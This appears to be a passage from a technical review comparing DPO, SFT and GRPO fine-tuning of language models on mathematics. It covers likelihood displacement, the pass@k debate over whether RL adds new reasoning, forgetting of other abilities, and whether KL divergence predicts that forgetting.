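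*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) connects likelihood displacement with four earlier reports that DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning. *ChainPrune* (2026) found that reasoning performance declined under both DPO and SimPO when the preferred solutions were the shorter ones. It attributes the decline to the tendency of the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected solutions to rise or fall together.

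Lanchantin and colleagues, however, found that the probability of preferred responses did not fall much in their mathematics runs, where each pair consisted of two separately sampled solutions. Such pairs probably overlap less than a solution and an edited copy of it.

### Remedies for likelihood displacement

The most common remedy adds an SFT term, which raises the loss when the preferred solution becomes less likely. In the example above, DPO's loss fell by 0.180 while the preferred log-probability fell by 2. With any SFT weight above 0.09, the combined loss would therefore have risen.

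An anchored loss applies a penalty only when the preferred solution becomes less probable than it is under the reference model, whereas an SFT term keeps pushing the model towards the given solution throughout training.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) proposes multiplying the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.5, the margin in the example shrinks from 4 to −2 + 3 = 1. If both log-ratios fall by the same amount, ordinary DPO's loss stays the same, but this version's loss rises.

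Developers can also discard pairs whose responses differ by only a few tokens. Such pairs caused displacement in controlled settings, but on more varied data *Unintentional Unalignment* found that the number of differing tokens predicted displacement poorly, and that similarity between the model's internal representations of the two responses predicted it better.

Fresh pairs have the strongest results on mathematics, although Lanchantin and colleagues' gains over offline DPO may come partly from the newer reference model. Fresh pairs address the problem directly, because if probability moves to a new wrong answer, that answer soon appears among the rejected responses. The evidence for adding an SFT term is weaker, since it did not help in Lanchantin and colleagues' runs and ORPO's lead over DPO in Li's experiments was not significant.

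### GRPO on small models

GRPO does not train on fixed solutions, but it reuses the same problems, and the model can over-fit to them or to the reward. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* trained three models on GSM8K: DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model with 1.5B parameters, Nemotron-Mini-4B-Instruct, and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat. It used groups of 4 and 16 rollouts and two random seeds. Most of the improvement came in about the first 500 steps.

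The 7B model received the highest reward on both training and held-out problems, while the 1.5B model had the highest accuracy. The reward evidently measured more than whether the final answer was correct, so a developer who chose between these models by reward would have picked the less accurate one. This comparison between models does not show that accuracy fell as reward rose within a run, which would be a clearer sign of over-fitting.

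Results on other mathematics tests are evidence against simple memorisation. On GSM-Plus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, the 7B model's pass@1 rose from 25.6% to 40.3% with groups of 4. On MATH-500, which differs more from GSM8K, it rose only from 15.0% to 15.5%, though the 1.5B model gained 4.9 points there with groups of 16.

GRPO improved 58 of 72 scores across six test sets. Seven scores fell and seven did not change, including six AIME scores that stayed at zero. Six of the seven declines were in pass@5, and the entropy of all three models' responses dropped during training, which together suggest that GRPO may have narrowed the range of responses. This evidence is weak, though, because six of the seven declines were on a NuminaMath sample of only 99 problems.

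Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, tested whether small models benefit from hard training problems. They gave Qwen 2.5 models a brief round of SFT, then ran GRPO with LoRA on four subjects from MATH, using either all five difficulty levels or only levels 1 to 3.

| Model | Levels 1–3 | Levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 21.5 | 18.7 |
| 1.5B | 38.4 | 36.6 |
| 3B | 46.9 | 47.0 |

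The easier set took about 45% as many training steps as the full set. At 1.5B, training on it also gave better results on the hard problems it left out, with 14.9% on level 5 against 12.5% for the full set. A random sample of the full set, the same size as the easier set, did worse than either, so the smaller amount of training does not explain the advantage.

Yadav and colleagues conclude that models below about 3B parameters lack the capacity to learn from hard problems, which only add noise to the updates. Another possible cause is their reward, which combined correctness with formatting. In a group with no correct answer, any difference in reward came from formatting alone, and dividing by the standard deviation turned that difference into a full-sized update. A run that rewarded only correctness would distinguish between the two explanations.

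Training on the same kind of problem as the test did not always give the best score either. On MATH problems with numerical answers, the 1.5B model scored 44.6% after GRPO on GSM8K and about 39% after GRPO on MATH. The 0.5B model did better after training on MATH (20% to 22%) than on GSM8K (16.3%). The difficulty limit may be specific to small models or to this recipe, since Chaudhry's 4B model made most of its GRPO gains on hard problems.

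### The dispute over pass@k

Narrowing became a major dispute after Yue, Chen and colleagues compared pretrained models with versions trained by GRPO in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 models of 7B to 32B, sampling as many as hundreds of answers per problem. The GRPO models solved more problems with one sample (pass@1), but the base models caught up and passed them as the number of samples, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128.

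In a separate set of runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily declined. After RL, more problems had success rates near 100%, which raises pass@1, but more also had a success rate of zero, which lowers pass@256.

Pass@256 is very sensitive to small probabilities. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training lowers the success rate to 0.1%, that chance drops to 23%, but pass@1 on the problem falls by less than two percentage points. GRPO can therefore greatly improve average accuracy while making some rare solutions too unlikely to find in practice.

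Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. They also raised the RL model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower entropy explains only part of the gap. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower.

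Yue and colleagues concluded that RL favors reasoning the base model can already produce and adds no new reasoning. The pass@k curves support the first claim for the models they tested. The second claim rests partly on evidence from two AIME problems that the base model assigns high probability to the RL model's responses. By contrast, a model trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's long solutions scored higher than its base model at every k. SFT on a stronger model's solutions can evidently teach methods that the base model rarely or never produces, though this model had a much stronger teacher and different data from the GRPO models.

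One reply is that the RL runs were too short. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites Liu and colleagues, who argue that earlier studies stopped after a few hundred steps and that longer training produces new solutions. It also cites Wu and colleagues, who found that RL occasionally produces correct solutions the base model did not reach.

Another reply is that the effect of RL may depend on where it starts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL to checkpoints taken during pretraining. RL on its own raised both pass@1 and pass@32, while RL after SFT only sharpened what the model already did. In Yue and colleagues' tests, though, the base models often took the lead only at larger k, and a gain at pass@32 does not rule out that happening here too.

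Yao and colleagues argue that both sides are right about different stages of training. For a response of one token, they show how the expected update changes each option's logit, the score that goes into the softmax. If the advantages average zero under the current policy, their formula reduces to

expected change in the logit of v = learning rate × π(v) × A(v),

where A(v) is the advantage of option v. An option that the model rarely samples therefore moves slowly, however good it is.

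Suppose a model uses a common method with probability 0.60 and a rare method with probability 0.01. The common method succeeds 60% of the time, the rare method always succeeds, and all other methods fail. The average reward is then 0.37. The common method's logit rises in proportion to 0.60 × (0.60 − 0.37) = 0.138, and the rare method's logit rises in proportion to 0.01 × (1 − 0.37) ≈ 0.006. Although the rare method is better, its probability falls at first because the common method's logit grows so much faster. Yao and colleagues call this the exploitation stage.

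If the common method's probability has reached 0.98, with the rare method and failures at 0.01 each, the average reward is 0.598 and the common method has almost no advantage left. The rare method's logit now rises about twice as fast as the common one's, and its probability begins to grow. This is the exploration stage, in which longer training can widen the range of problems a model solves.

The second stage requires the rare method to earn a higher reward than the common one. If both always reach the right answer, a 0/1 reward gives them the same advantage, so training does not favor the rare one. Small groups of rollouts also often contain no rare methods. The account therefore explains how long training could find better methods, but not how it would restore variety among equally good ones.

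Yao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, with ordinary GRPO and with a version that uses only negative advantages. That version lowers the probability of below-average responses, and the removed probability shifts to the model's other responses.

| Training | AIME 2024 pass@1 | AIME 2024 pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 66.7 | 6.4 | 46.7 |
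| GRPO | 22.6 | 73.3 | 9.2 | 46.7 |
| GRPO, negative advantages only | 23.6 | 73.3 | 9.5 | 66.7 |

Ordinary GRPO did no worse than the base model at k = 256 on either test, although Yue and colleagues had found that another RL-trained version of the same model did. The loss of coverage therefore depends on the training recipe. The negative-only version solved six more AIME 2025 problems than the other two at k = 256, with no loss at pass@1, and ended with higher entropy than the base model.

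Each test has only 30 problems, so these differences need to be replicated on larger sets. The runs also barely test the two-stage account, because ordinary GRPO's entropy fell sharply during training and did not recover.

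## Whether the training costs other abilities

A model that improves at mathematics may get worse at writing programs, following instructions or refusing dangerous requests. Li's mild training runs caused almost no such forgetting. Two groups that trained harder and tested more widely found that SFT made the model lose much of its earlier ability, while GRPO made it lose almost none. Later studies traced a good part of the loss under SFT to the training settings, and found cases in which GRPO causes forgetting too.

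### Trade-off curves for SFT and GRPO

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics questions from the public Open-Reasoner-Zero collection. GRPO used a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. The researchers measured forgetting by the average score on six benchmarks mostly unrelated to the training questions. Four have fixed answer options: HellaSwag, WinoGrande, MMLU (exam questions on 57 subjects) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The other two need free-form responses. IFEval tests whether the model follows instructions such as a word limit, and HumanEval consists of short programming problems.

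The group trained dozens of models with different settings, because a model that has learned little has usually forgotten little as well, which makes comparing a single SFT run with a single GRPO run unreliable. They plotted each model's six-benchmark average against its accuracy on the new task. For each method, the runs that no other run beat on both measures form the Pareto frontier, which shows the best average the method kept at each level of new-task accuracy. The group then fitted a smooth curve to each method's runs within two accuracy points of its frontier. The gap between the SFT and GRPO curves at the same new-task accuracy is the difference in how much of the six-benchmark average the two methods lose.

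With GRPO, accuracy on mathematics rose while the six-benchmark average hardly changed. SFT lowered the average, most steeply in mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss. The group also trained the model on chemistry questions and on tool use, meaning calls to outside programs. On these tasks, the model trained with SFT kept some of its old ability while gains were modest, but lost it quickly as accuracy on the new task approached its maximum. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

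The settings that Shenfeld and colleagues list allow 80 combinations for SFT and 10 for GRPO, so their search had more chances to find a good compromise for SFT. The learning rates also overlapped, at 1 to 9 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 1 to 5 × 10⁻⁵ for GRPO, whereas SFT took much larger steps in several of the earlier comparisons.

A model can score lower on a benchmark because it writes its answers differently, even if it has lost no ability. To check for this, the group gave random Wikipedia paragraphs to SFT and GRPO models that had reached similar accuracy on the new task. They then measured whether paragraphs that were neighbours in the base model's internal representations were still neighbours in each trained model's. On a scale where 1 means full agreement, the GRPO model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, so SFT had apparently changed more than the format of the answers.

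### Why the gap was widest in mathematics

Mathematics probably showed the widest gap because of the source of its SFT data, though Shenfeld and colleagues do not explain the result. The mathematics questions came with final answers but no worked solutions, so they used DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, to generate up to 16 solutions to each question and kept one that reached the right answer. This gave them a solution for 96% of the questions. They used GPT-4o in the same way for the chemistry questions.

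DeepSeek-R1 writes long solutions full of checks and abandoned attempts, while Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct normally writes short, direct ones. GPT-4o's answers are closer to what an ordinary instruction-tuned model produces. A model trained to imitate R1 must therefore change its output a great deal before its accuracy improves, which would explain why even small gains in accuracy came with large losses in other abilities. If this is right, the steep curve results from imitating a very different style, and SFT on mathematics in general may harm other abilities less. SFT on the 3B model's own correct solutions to the same questions would test this.

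The length of the runs may also have mattered. In Ren and colleagues' longer SFT runs, scores on other tasks fell and then recovered. Shenfeld and colleagues' SFT runs lasted one or two epochs, so some of them may have stopped when scores were near their lowest.

### On-policy data and negative examples

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions to separate the effects of on-policy data and negative examples. Online training on correct samples alone kept most of the old abilities, much like GRPO. SimPO, an offline method that uses negative examples, behaved much like SFT. They conclude that on-policy data protects old abilities and that negative examples do not. This contradicts an earlier explanation by Lai and colleagues (2025), who had credited the negative examples.

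The on-policy half of the test is convincing, because GRPO and correct-samples-only training drew on the same source of responses but treated wrong ones differently. The offline half is weaker, because SimPO's preferred answers were the same GPT-4o answers that SFT learned from, and its rejected answers came from another outside model. The forgetting could have come from the offline preference loss or from imitating GPT-4o. Training SimPO on pairs written by the 3B model itself would have separated these explanations. The group also tested only one model on one task, which was not mathematics.

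### Gains and losses on an arithmetic game

Chen and colleagues reached the same conclusion with other models and tasks. One task was Countdown, in which the model must combine whole numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target, using each number once. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the SFT responses, and a program removed the wrong ones. GRPO sampled five responses to each problem and used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05. Runs without the penalty gave a similar result on Countdown. Training lasted two epochs for each method.

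The table shows changes in percentage points. The last column averages five other tests: IFEval, MMLU, the MATH competition problems and two tests of whether the model handles harmful requests safely. REINFORCE uses no group average, and in these runs wrong responses received a reward of 0.

| Model | Method | Countdown | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | +25.5 | −36.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | REINFORCE | +7.5 | +0.8 |
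| Llama 3.1 8B | GRPO | +60.4 | +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | SFT | +10.4 | −29.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | REINFORCE | +11.9 | +0.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GRPO | +29.2 | +0.3 |

With the Llama model, GRPO gained more than twice as much as SFT on the game and lost nothing elsewhere. REINFORCE lost nothing either, so GRPO's group comparison seems to help the model learn the task but not to be what protects its other abilities. But REINFORCE also learned much less than GRPO on the Llama model, which may have kept its other abilities because it changed so little. The Qwen model gives a fairer comparison because REINFORCE and SFT gained about the same on it, and only SFT caused forgetting.

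The losses under SFT are so large that the model has probably stopped giving usable replies. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers to everyday requests with GPT-4's, the Llama model won 41.6% of the time before training on Countdown, 42.0% after GRPO and 0.0% after SFT.

The training data offer a partial explanation. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, examined the SFT responses that Chen and colleagues released for Countdown and found no reasoning in them. If the published runs used the same data, SFT taught the model to state an equation immediately, while GRPO let it try combinations first. That would explain some of the difference in gain as well as the collapse in conversation. Lin and colleagues found a similar gap between bare answers and worked solutions in a card game.

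Training on bare answers cannot be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues also found losses after SFT on the starting model's own correct responses. With Countdown as the training task, this lowered the average score on the other tests by 25.3 points for Llama 3.2 1B and 19.5 points for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. GRPO raised the Llama model's average by 0.6 points and lowered the Qwen model's by 0.9.

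### Why refreshing the SFT data helps

The models above that were trained on their own correct answers forgot about as much as models that copied a teacher, even though such training should, in theory, barely change a model. Chen and colleagues found that collecting new responses from the current model at the start of each epoch removed most of the forgetting. On IFEval and MMLU, with Qwen models of 1.5B and 7B, this version of SFT matched or exceeded the accuracy of SFT on the 70B model's responses and caused little or no more forgetting than GRPO. They did not test it on Countdown.

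The gradient helps to explain the difference. The gradient of log π is exactly zero when averaged over all the responses a model might write, weighted by their probabilities, because those probabilities always add up to 1. SFT on a large, unfiltered sample of the model's own text would therefore have no consistent direction at the first update. Removing the wrong answers gives the updates a consistent direction, towards answering correctly. This argument holds only while the model is still the one that wrote the responses. Once it has changed, further training on the same few responses teaches it their exact wording.

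Fitting a small stored sample perfectly would move a model far from the base model. Suppose the data hold five correct responses to a problem, each with a log-probability of −60 under the base model, a plausible value for a few hundred tokens. A model that fitted them perfectly would produce each one 20% of the time and never produce anything else. Its reverse KL from the base model would be 60 − ln 5, or 58.4 nats. If the base model is right half the time, the nearest always-correct policy is only 0.69 nats away, but it spreads its probability over a vast number of correct responses, not just the five in the data.

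Refreshing the data interrupts this process. Each new set reflects what the model now writes, so phrases that the previous round happened to favour are no longer targets unless the model produces them often. GRPO refreshes the data at every step. Refreshing once an epoch is more efficient, because the model can generate all the responses in large batches, and in these experiments it was often sufficient.

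Chen and colleagues also applied ordinary SFT to the responses that a GRPO run generated during training. The resulting model improved slightly less than the GRPO model and forgot slightly more. Training with the SFT loss can therefore preserve old abilities when the data are close to what the model would write.

### How much of SFT's forgetting comes from its settings

Joshi and colleagues dispute the view that SFT causes forgetting because its data are off-policy. They argue that earlier comparisons used overly aggressive training settings, often because researchers choose settings by accuracy on the new task alone. In one experiment, they trained Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct on tool use. Lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁵ and the batch size from 64 to 16 reduced the tool-use score by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 more points on the average of six other benchmarks. The tool-use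 test has 97 examples, so choosing by tool-use score alone would have favored the more aggressive settings because of a single example.

They then repeated four of Chen and colleagues' experiments with Llama models, using three random seeds for each setting. In each cell below, the first figure is the change on the trained task and the second is the average change on five other tests, both in points.

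| Trained task and model | SFT, original settings | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 8B | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| IFEval, 8B | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| MMLU, 1B | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| IFEval, 1B | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

On MMLU with the 8B model, gentler SFT matched GRPO's gain without forgetting, even though its training data still came from another model. The original SFT settings had produced a smaller gain and a loss of 33 points, so they were poor settings for the task. GRPO kept an advantage with the 1B model. On MMLU, it produced a larger gain and less forgetting than gentler SFT. On IFEval, its gain was 3 points smaller, but it also caused 3.6 points less forgetting.

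Chen and colleagues had tried lowering the learning rate tenfold for SFT on the model's own answers. This reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs. Joshi and colleagues also reduced the batch size, from 128 to 16 or 32. With a fixed number of epochs, a batch of 16 gives eight times as many updates as a batch of 128, so the model can change as much overall through smaller steps. The published settings are also inconsistent. Chen and colleagues' appendix gives a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 8B model, but Joshi and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the comparison runs they based on the released training script.

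The reply is weaker against Shenfeld and colleagues' results in mathematics. Joshi and colleagues did not rerun that experiment, and Shenfeld and colleagues had searched over settings and compared the best trade-offs. Their search included the pair that worked so well for tool use, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ with a batch size of 16. That was the lowest learning rate they tried, so a lower one might still have narrowed the gap for their 3B model.

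### What the reply leaves open about mathematics

Joshi and colleagues do not train any model on mathematics. Their main tasks are chemistry questions, tool use and questions from the American bar examination, and they left out Countdown because its SFT responses contain no reasoning. Their appendix does include mathematics among the abilities a model might lose. The figures below are for Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct, with the settings that gave the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change on old tasks. The average covers nine kinds of test, including MATH.

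| SFT on | Gain on new task | Change in average | Change on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | +34.6 | −1.4 | −2.1 |
| Tool use | +28.5 | −2.8 | −2.9 |
| Law | +23.3 | −9.9 | −19.4 |

SFT on law reduced the model's accuracy on competition mathematics by more than a quarter, even with carefully chosen settings. The 14B model lost about as much, falling from 76.2% to 56.6%. The main experiments compared SFT with self-distillation, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model that can see the given answer guides the model's own attempts. Self-distillation improved performance on law more than SFT did, and lowered MATH accuracy by only about 2 points at 7B and 4 at 14B. On-policy training seems to help most when the new task requires a large change in the model. Learning from R1's long solutions may be another such task, but nobody has yet compared gentler SFT with GRPO on them at equal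 accuracy.

The choice of test also affects how much forgetting a study finds. At the highest learning rate, Joshi and colleagues found that scores on free-form tests (programming, mathematics, instruction following and safety) fell by 20 to 49 points, while scores on tests with fixed options fell by 3 to 8. A model can apparently lose the ability to write a usable answer while still ranking the right option first. Four of the six benchmarks in Shenfeld and colleagues' average have fixed options, so the average may understate the loss. Li's three general benchmarks also all have fixed options.

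Finding settings that preserve old abilities requires testing those abilities during the search, which adds work. Joshi and colleagues reduced this work by starting with the smallest batch size and running a binary search over learning rates, going lower whenever the average score on old tasks dropped by more than 2 points. This took 4 runs instead of 21 and found the best setting for two of the three tasks. In Li's timings, one GRPO run on a 1.5B model took as long as 12 SFT runs, so SFT could remain faster even after such a search. Self-distillation also needed settings chosen to preserve old abilities, though it tolerated a wider range of learning rates. GRPO may have the same advantage, but Joshi and colleagues did not vary its settings in this way.

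### Training on several tasks in turn

Most of these studies train a model on one new task. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL models, which read images as well as text, on five tasks one after another: medical images, navigation, visual mathematics, puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets on which the models started with low scores, because old datasets may have appeared in pretraining and would then be easy to retain.

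For each task they recorded accuracy immediately after training on it and again at the end of the whole sequence. These are the averages over the five tasks:

| Model | Method | Just after each task | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | SFT | 57.5 | 35.3 |
| 2B | GRPO | 55.9 | 44.3 |
| 4B | SFT | 62.8 | 40.3 |
| 4B | GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 |
| 8B | SFT | 62.6 | 42.6 |
| 8B | GRPO | 66.1 | 56.6 |

GRPO forgot a good deal, though about half as much as SFT. The averages slightly hide the loss, because the model has no time to forget the fifth task. Over the first four tasks alone, the 4B model lost an average of 13.6 points with GRPO and 28.1 with SFT. Some of the mathematics survived the two tasks that followed it. The 4B model finished at 56.2% on visual mathematics under GRPO, compared with 39.1% before any training. Under SFT it finished at 37.4%, only 2 points above where it began. (The two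 starting scores differ because Luo and colleagues measured a separate baseline for each method.)

The 4B model also lost abilities that it had before the sequence began. Its average on eleven outside benchmarks fell from 59.5% to 53.1% with GRPO and to 44.9% with SFT. An average over mathematics tests would not have shown most of the loss under GRPO. Two of three visual mathematics benchmarks improved and the third fell by 2 points, while accuracy on questions about everyday photographs fell from 68.2% to 47.6%.

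A similar experiment with text gave GRPO a much better result. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a language model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in that order. After the fourth task the GRPO model was above its starting score in every category they tested. They also tested the model after GRPO on mathematics alone, which is the most direct evidence here on what such training costs:

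| Test | Before | After GRPO on mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| AIME | 32.7 | 44.7 |
| Programming | 46.7 | 52.9 |
| Tool use | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| Graduate-level science | 62.9 | 62.8 |
| Logic puzzles | 81.6 | 80.8 |
| General knowledge | 86.0 | 85.7 |

The three losses are all below 1 point, and the model improved at programming and tool use without training on either.

The difficulty of the new tasks may explain why GRPO forgot in one sequence and not in the other. Luo and colleagues' 4B model began at 21% on navigation and 25% on the puzzles, so training had to change its behaviour a lot. Wang and colleagues' model began with moderate or high scores on most of its tasks. Chen and colleagues' bell-curve simulation is consistent with this explanation. When they moved the new task's peak further from the model's spare peak, the RL-like method began to lose the old peak too. The explanation is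 still a guess, because the two sequences also differ in their models, rewards and use of images.

Wang and colleagues' main finding concerns another on-policy method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). The model writes its own responses, and a copy given extra information, such as feedback on the attempt, supplies a target for every token. SDPO learned faster than GRPO at first, reaching 56.4% in mathematics compared with GRPO's 44.7%. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had dropped to 34.4% and its tool-use score to 9.9%. A version that updated the teacher copy more quickly to match the student collapsed during the third task and scored near zero.

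On-policy data alone therefore does not protect a model from losing other abilities. Wang and colleagues distinguish the source of the responses from how the loss uses them. GRPO gives a whole response one score, while SDPO corrects every token and so repeats any quirk of the teacher many times in each response. When the teacher is a copy of the student, those quirks return to the teacher and grow. Joshi and colleagues' on-policy method was a form of self-distillation, so their comparison is limited evidence about GRPO.

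### Where DPO falls

The best evidence on DPO comes from outside mathematics. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) trained seven instruction-tuned models of 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data. Before and after training, it tested each model on 28 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, default behaviour (such as reply length and willingness to answer) and reliability in following instructions. It compared DPO with instruction fine-tuning (SFT on requests and model answers) and reported each change as a percentage of the starting score.

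In the main runs, instruction fine-tuning had five times DPO's learning rate and a different mixture of data. Thede and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the same number of examples, mixture of subjects, learning rate and batch size. DPO lost about 2.5% on average and instruction fine-tuning lost 12.7%, a gap too large to attribute to data volume or step size. However, the methods may learn different amounts under equal settings, and a method that gained less on law would be expected to forget less. In the main runs, the researchers had chosen learning rates that gave similar accuracy on the legal and medical tasks, and DPO forgot less there too, which partly addresses this concern.

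The DPO loss in the main runs included an SFT term on the preferred response, with a weight of 0.2. This term guards against likelihood displacement, so DPO may perform worse than this result suggests when other researchers run it without the term.

In this study, mathematics is one of the abilities that training might damage. DPO largely preserved scores on the group of skills that includes GSM8K and programming. Instruction fine-tuning on legal data lowered those scores by 4.3% in Llama models and 11.3% in Gemma models, mainly in mathematics and programming, while Qwen models stayed stable. Applying DPO after instruction fine-tuning recovered part of the lost mathematical ability. Instruction fine-tuning also shortened the reasoning. Llama models wrote 13.6% fewer steps, which may explain why they did worse on multi-step problems. DPO lowered performance in other languages by about 9% in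 some models.

These results show that DPO on legal or medical preferences does little harm to mathematics, but not how DPO on mathematics affects other abilities. Preference pairs in mathematics are often nearly identical, which raises the risk of likelihood displacement. There is little direct evidence about the effect on other abilities, mainly Li's null result on general benchmarks and the improvement on open-ended requests in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs.

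Shenfeld and colleagues' SimPO result should not be used to fill the gap, because SimPO's loss contains no reference model. As they write it, the loss depends on log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x) − 1. Suppose an outside model wrote both answers, and the base model gives the preferred one a log-probability of −300 and the rejected one −100. For the sigmoid in the loss to reach 0.95, SimPO must raise the difference from −200 to about +4, a shift of 204 nats. DPO measures only the change in this difference since the start of training, so with β at 0.1 it needs a shift of about 29 nats, whatever the initial difference. On such a pair, SimPO pushes the model much further from its starting point and could forget more for that reason alone.

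CapTrack's DPO results are also evidence that forgetting can be prevented without on-policy data. All seven models forgot little, even though their preference pairs came from the same fixed datasets. Gentler SFT on another model's responses also caused little forgetting in most of Joshi and colleagues' runs. On-policy data makes forgetting easier to avoid, but other ways of limiting how much the model changes can also work.

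Thede and colleagues trained their medium-sized models on legal data with GRPO. On average, the models forgot about as much as with DPO, though some lost more of their ability to follow instructions and formats. This is the closest available comparison of the two methods on forgetting. A comparison for mathematics would involve training models with each method on the same problems to the same accuracy, then giving them free-form tests.

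## Whether KL divergence and weight changes predict the loss

A developer who trains a model on mathematics can't test everything else the model can do, but could monitor forgetting during training if some easily measured change in the model predicted it. Shenfeld and colleagues propose forward KL, KL(base || trained), measured on the prompts of the new task. Under their "empirical forgetting law", two models with the same forward KL have forgotten about the same amount, whether they were trained with SFT or RL. Later measurements support a weaker claim, that GRPO usually leaves both KL and forgetting low. Among models trained in other ways, or on different tasks, KL doesn't reliably predict forgetting.

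### Handwritten digits with several right answers

Most of the evidence for the law comes from a small image classifier, because testing many predictors takes more training runs than is practical with large language models. Shenfeld and colleagues modified MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. In their version, ParityMNIST, any even label (0, 2, 4, 6 or 8) is correct for a picture of a 4. Many different policies can therefore be perfectly accurate, just as a mathematics problem can have several valid solutions.

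The network first learned this task together with FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, using 500 images from each. In this stage, every digit picture had a random label of the right parity. The researchers then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing.

They compared GRPO, with and without a KL penalty, with SFT on different sets of labels. One set labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another chose at random between 0 and 4 for even digits, and between 1 and 5 for odd ones. Both are fully correct, but they demand different amounts of change. Suppose the network starts by giving each even label a probability of 20%, and SFT continues until each unused label has 1%:

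| Labels used for even digits | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 2.08 | 1.39 |
| 0 or 4 | 1.44 | 0.77 |
| All five, in the starting proportions | 0 | 0 |

The experiment used 15 learning rates, two schedules and intermediate checkpoints, which gave about 500 trained networks per method. A quadratic function of forward KL accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The two sets of SFT labels gave different trade-offs between new and old accuracy, but their points fell on the same KL curve.

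Part of this close fit comes from the design. Checkpoints from one run are not independent, and KL and forgetting both tend to grow as training continues. The amount by which the weights have changed also tends to grow, though, and it predicted forgetting much less well:

| Measured change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Squared-difference (L2) distance between outputs | 0.56 |
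| Internal activations, two measures | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Weights, largest stretching effect (spectral norm) | 0.58 |
| Weights, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The importance weighting uses the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions on the old task depend on each weight. Some networks did not forget even though their weights changed a lot, while others forgot after small changes. The results support measuring outputs rather than weights, but they are weaker evidence about the direction of KL, since forward and reverse KL differ by only 0.03.

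### SFT on the closest correct labels

A good fit doesn't show that a large KL causes forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this more directly by choosing SFT labels that kept KL as small as possible. For each image, they sampled training labels only from those with the right parity, in the same relative proportions as the starting network. This gives the always-correct policy closest to that network.

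SFT on these labels forgot less than GRPO at the same accuracy on the new task, so the SFT loss itself did not cause the forgetting in the other SFT runs. The result is also consistent with the theory that gradient-based RL tends towards nearby solutions without always finding the nearest one. In another test, SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched that network's trade-off between new-task accuracy and forgetting.

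This intervention is stronger evidence than the curve, but it doesn't isolate the effect of KL. Labels close to the network's existing predictions also produce smaller gradients, so the weights and internal activations probably changed less too. The test is also especially easy for such labels, because pretraining had already taught the network to spread its probability over all five, and a well-pretrained network would need hardly any further change.

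Nobody can list every correct response a language model could give, with its probability. The nearest practical equivalent is SFT on the model's own correct answers. This caused heavy forgetting in Chen and colleagues' Countdown runs, where the model learned a small stored sample of responses instead of the whole distribution.

### The fit in language models

Shenfeld and colleagues found the same kind of relation in language models, but the quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71. They attribute the remaining scatter to errors in estimating KL and accuracy, and point out that the deviations from the curve average zero. But deviations average zero in any ordinary least-squares fit with a constant term, whether the scatter comes from measurement error or from a cause the fit leaves out.

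On the chemistry questions, GRPO and online training on correct samples reached a given accuracy with a much smaller KL than SFT or SimPO did. These two on-policy methods also forgot little. KL therefore distinguished the methods that forgot little from those that forgot more, but this is an easier test than predicting how much a particular model has forgotten.

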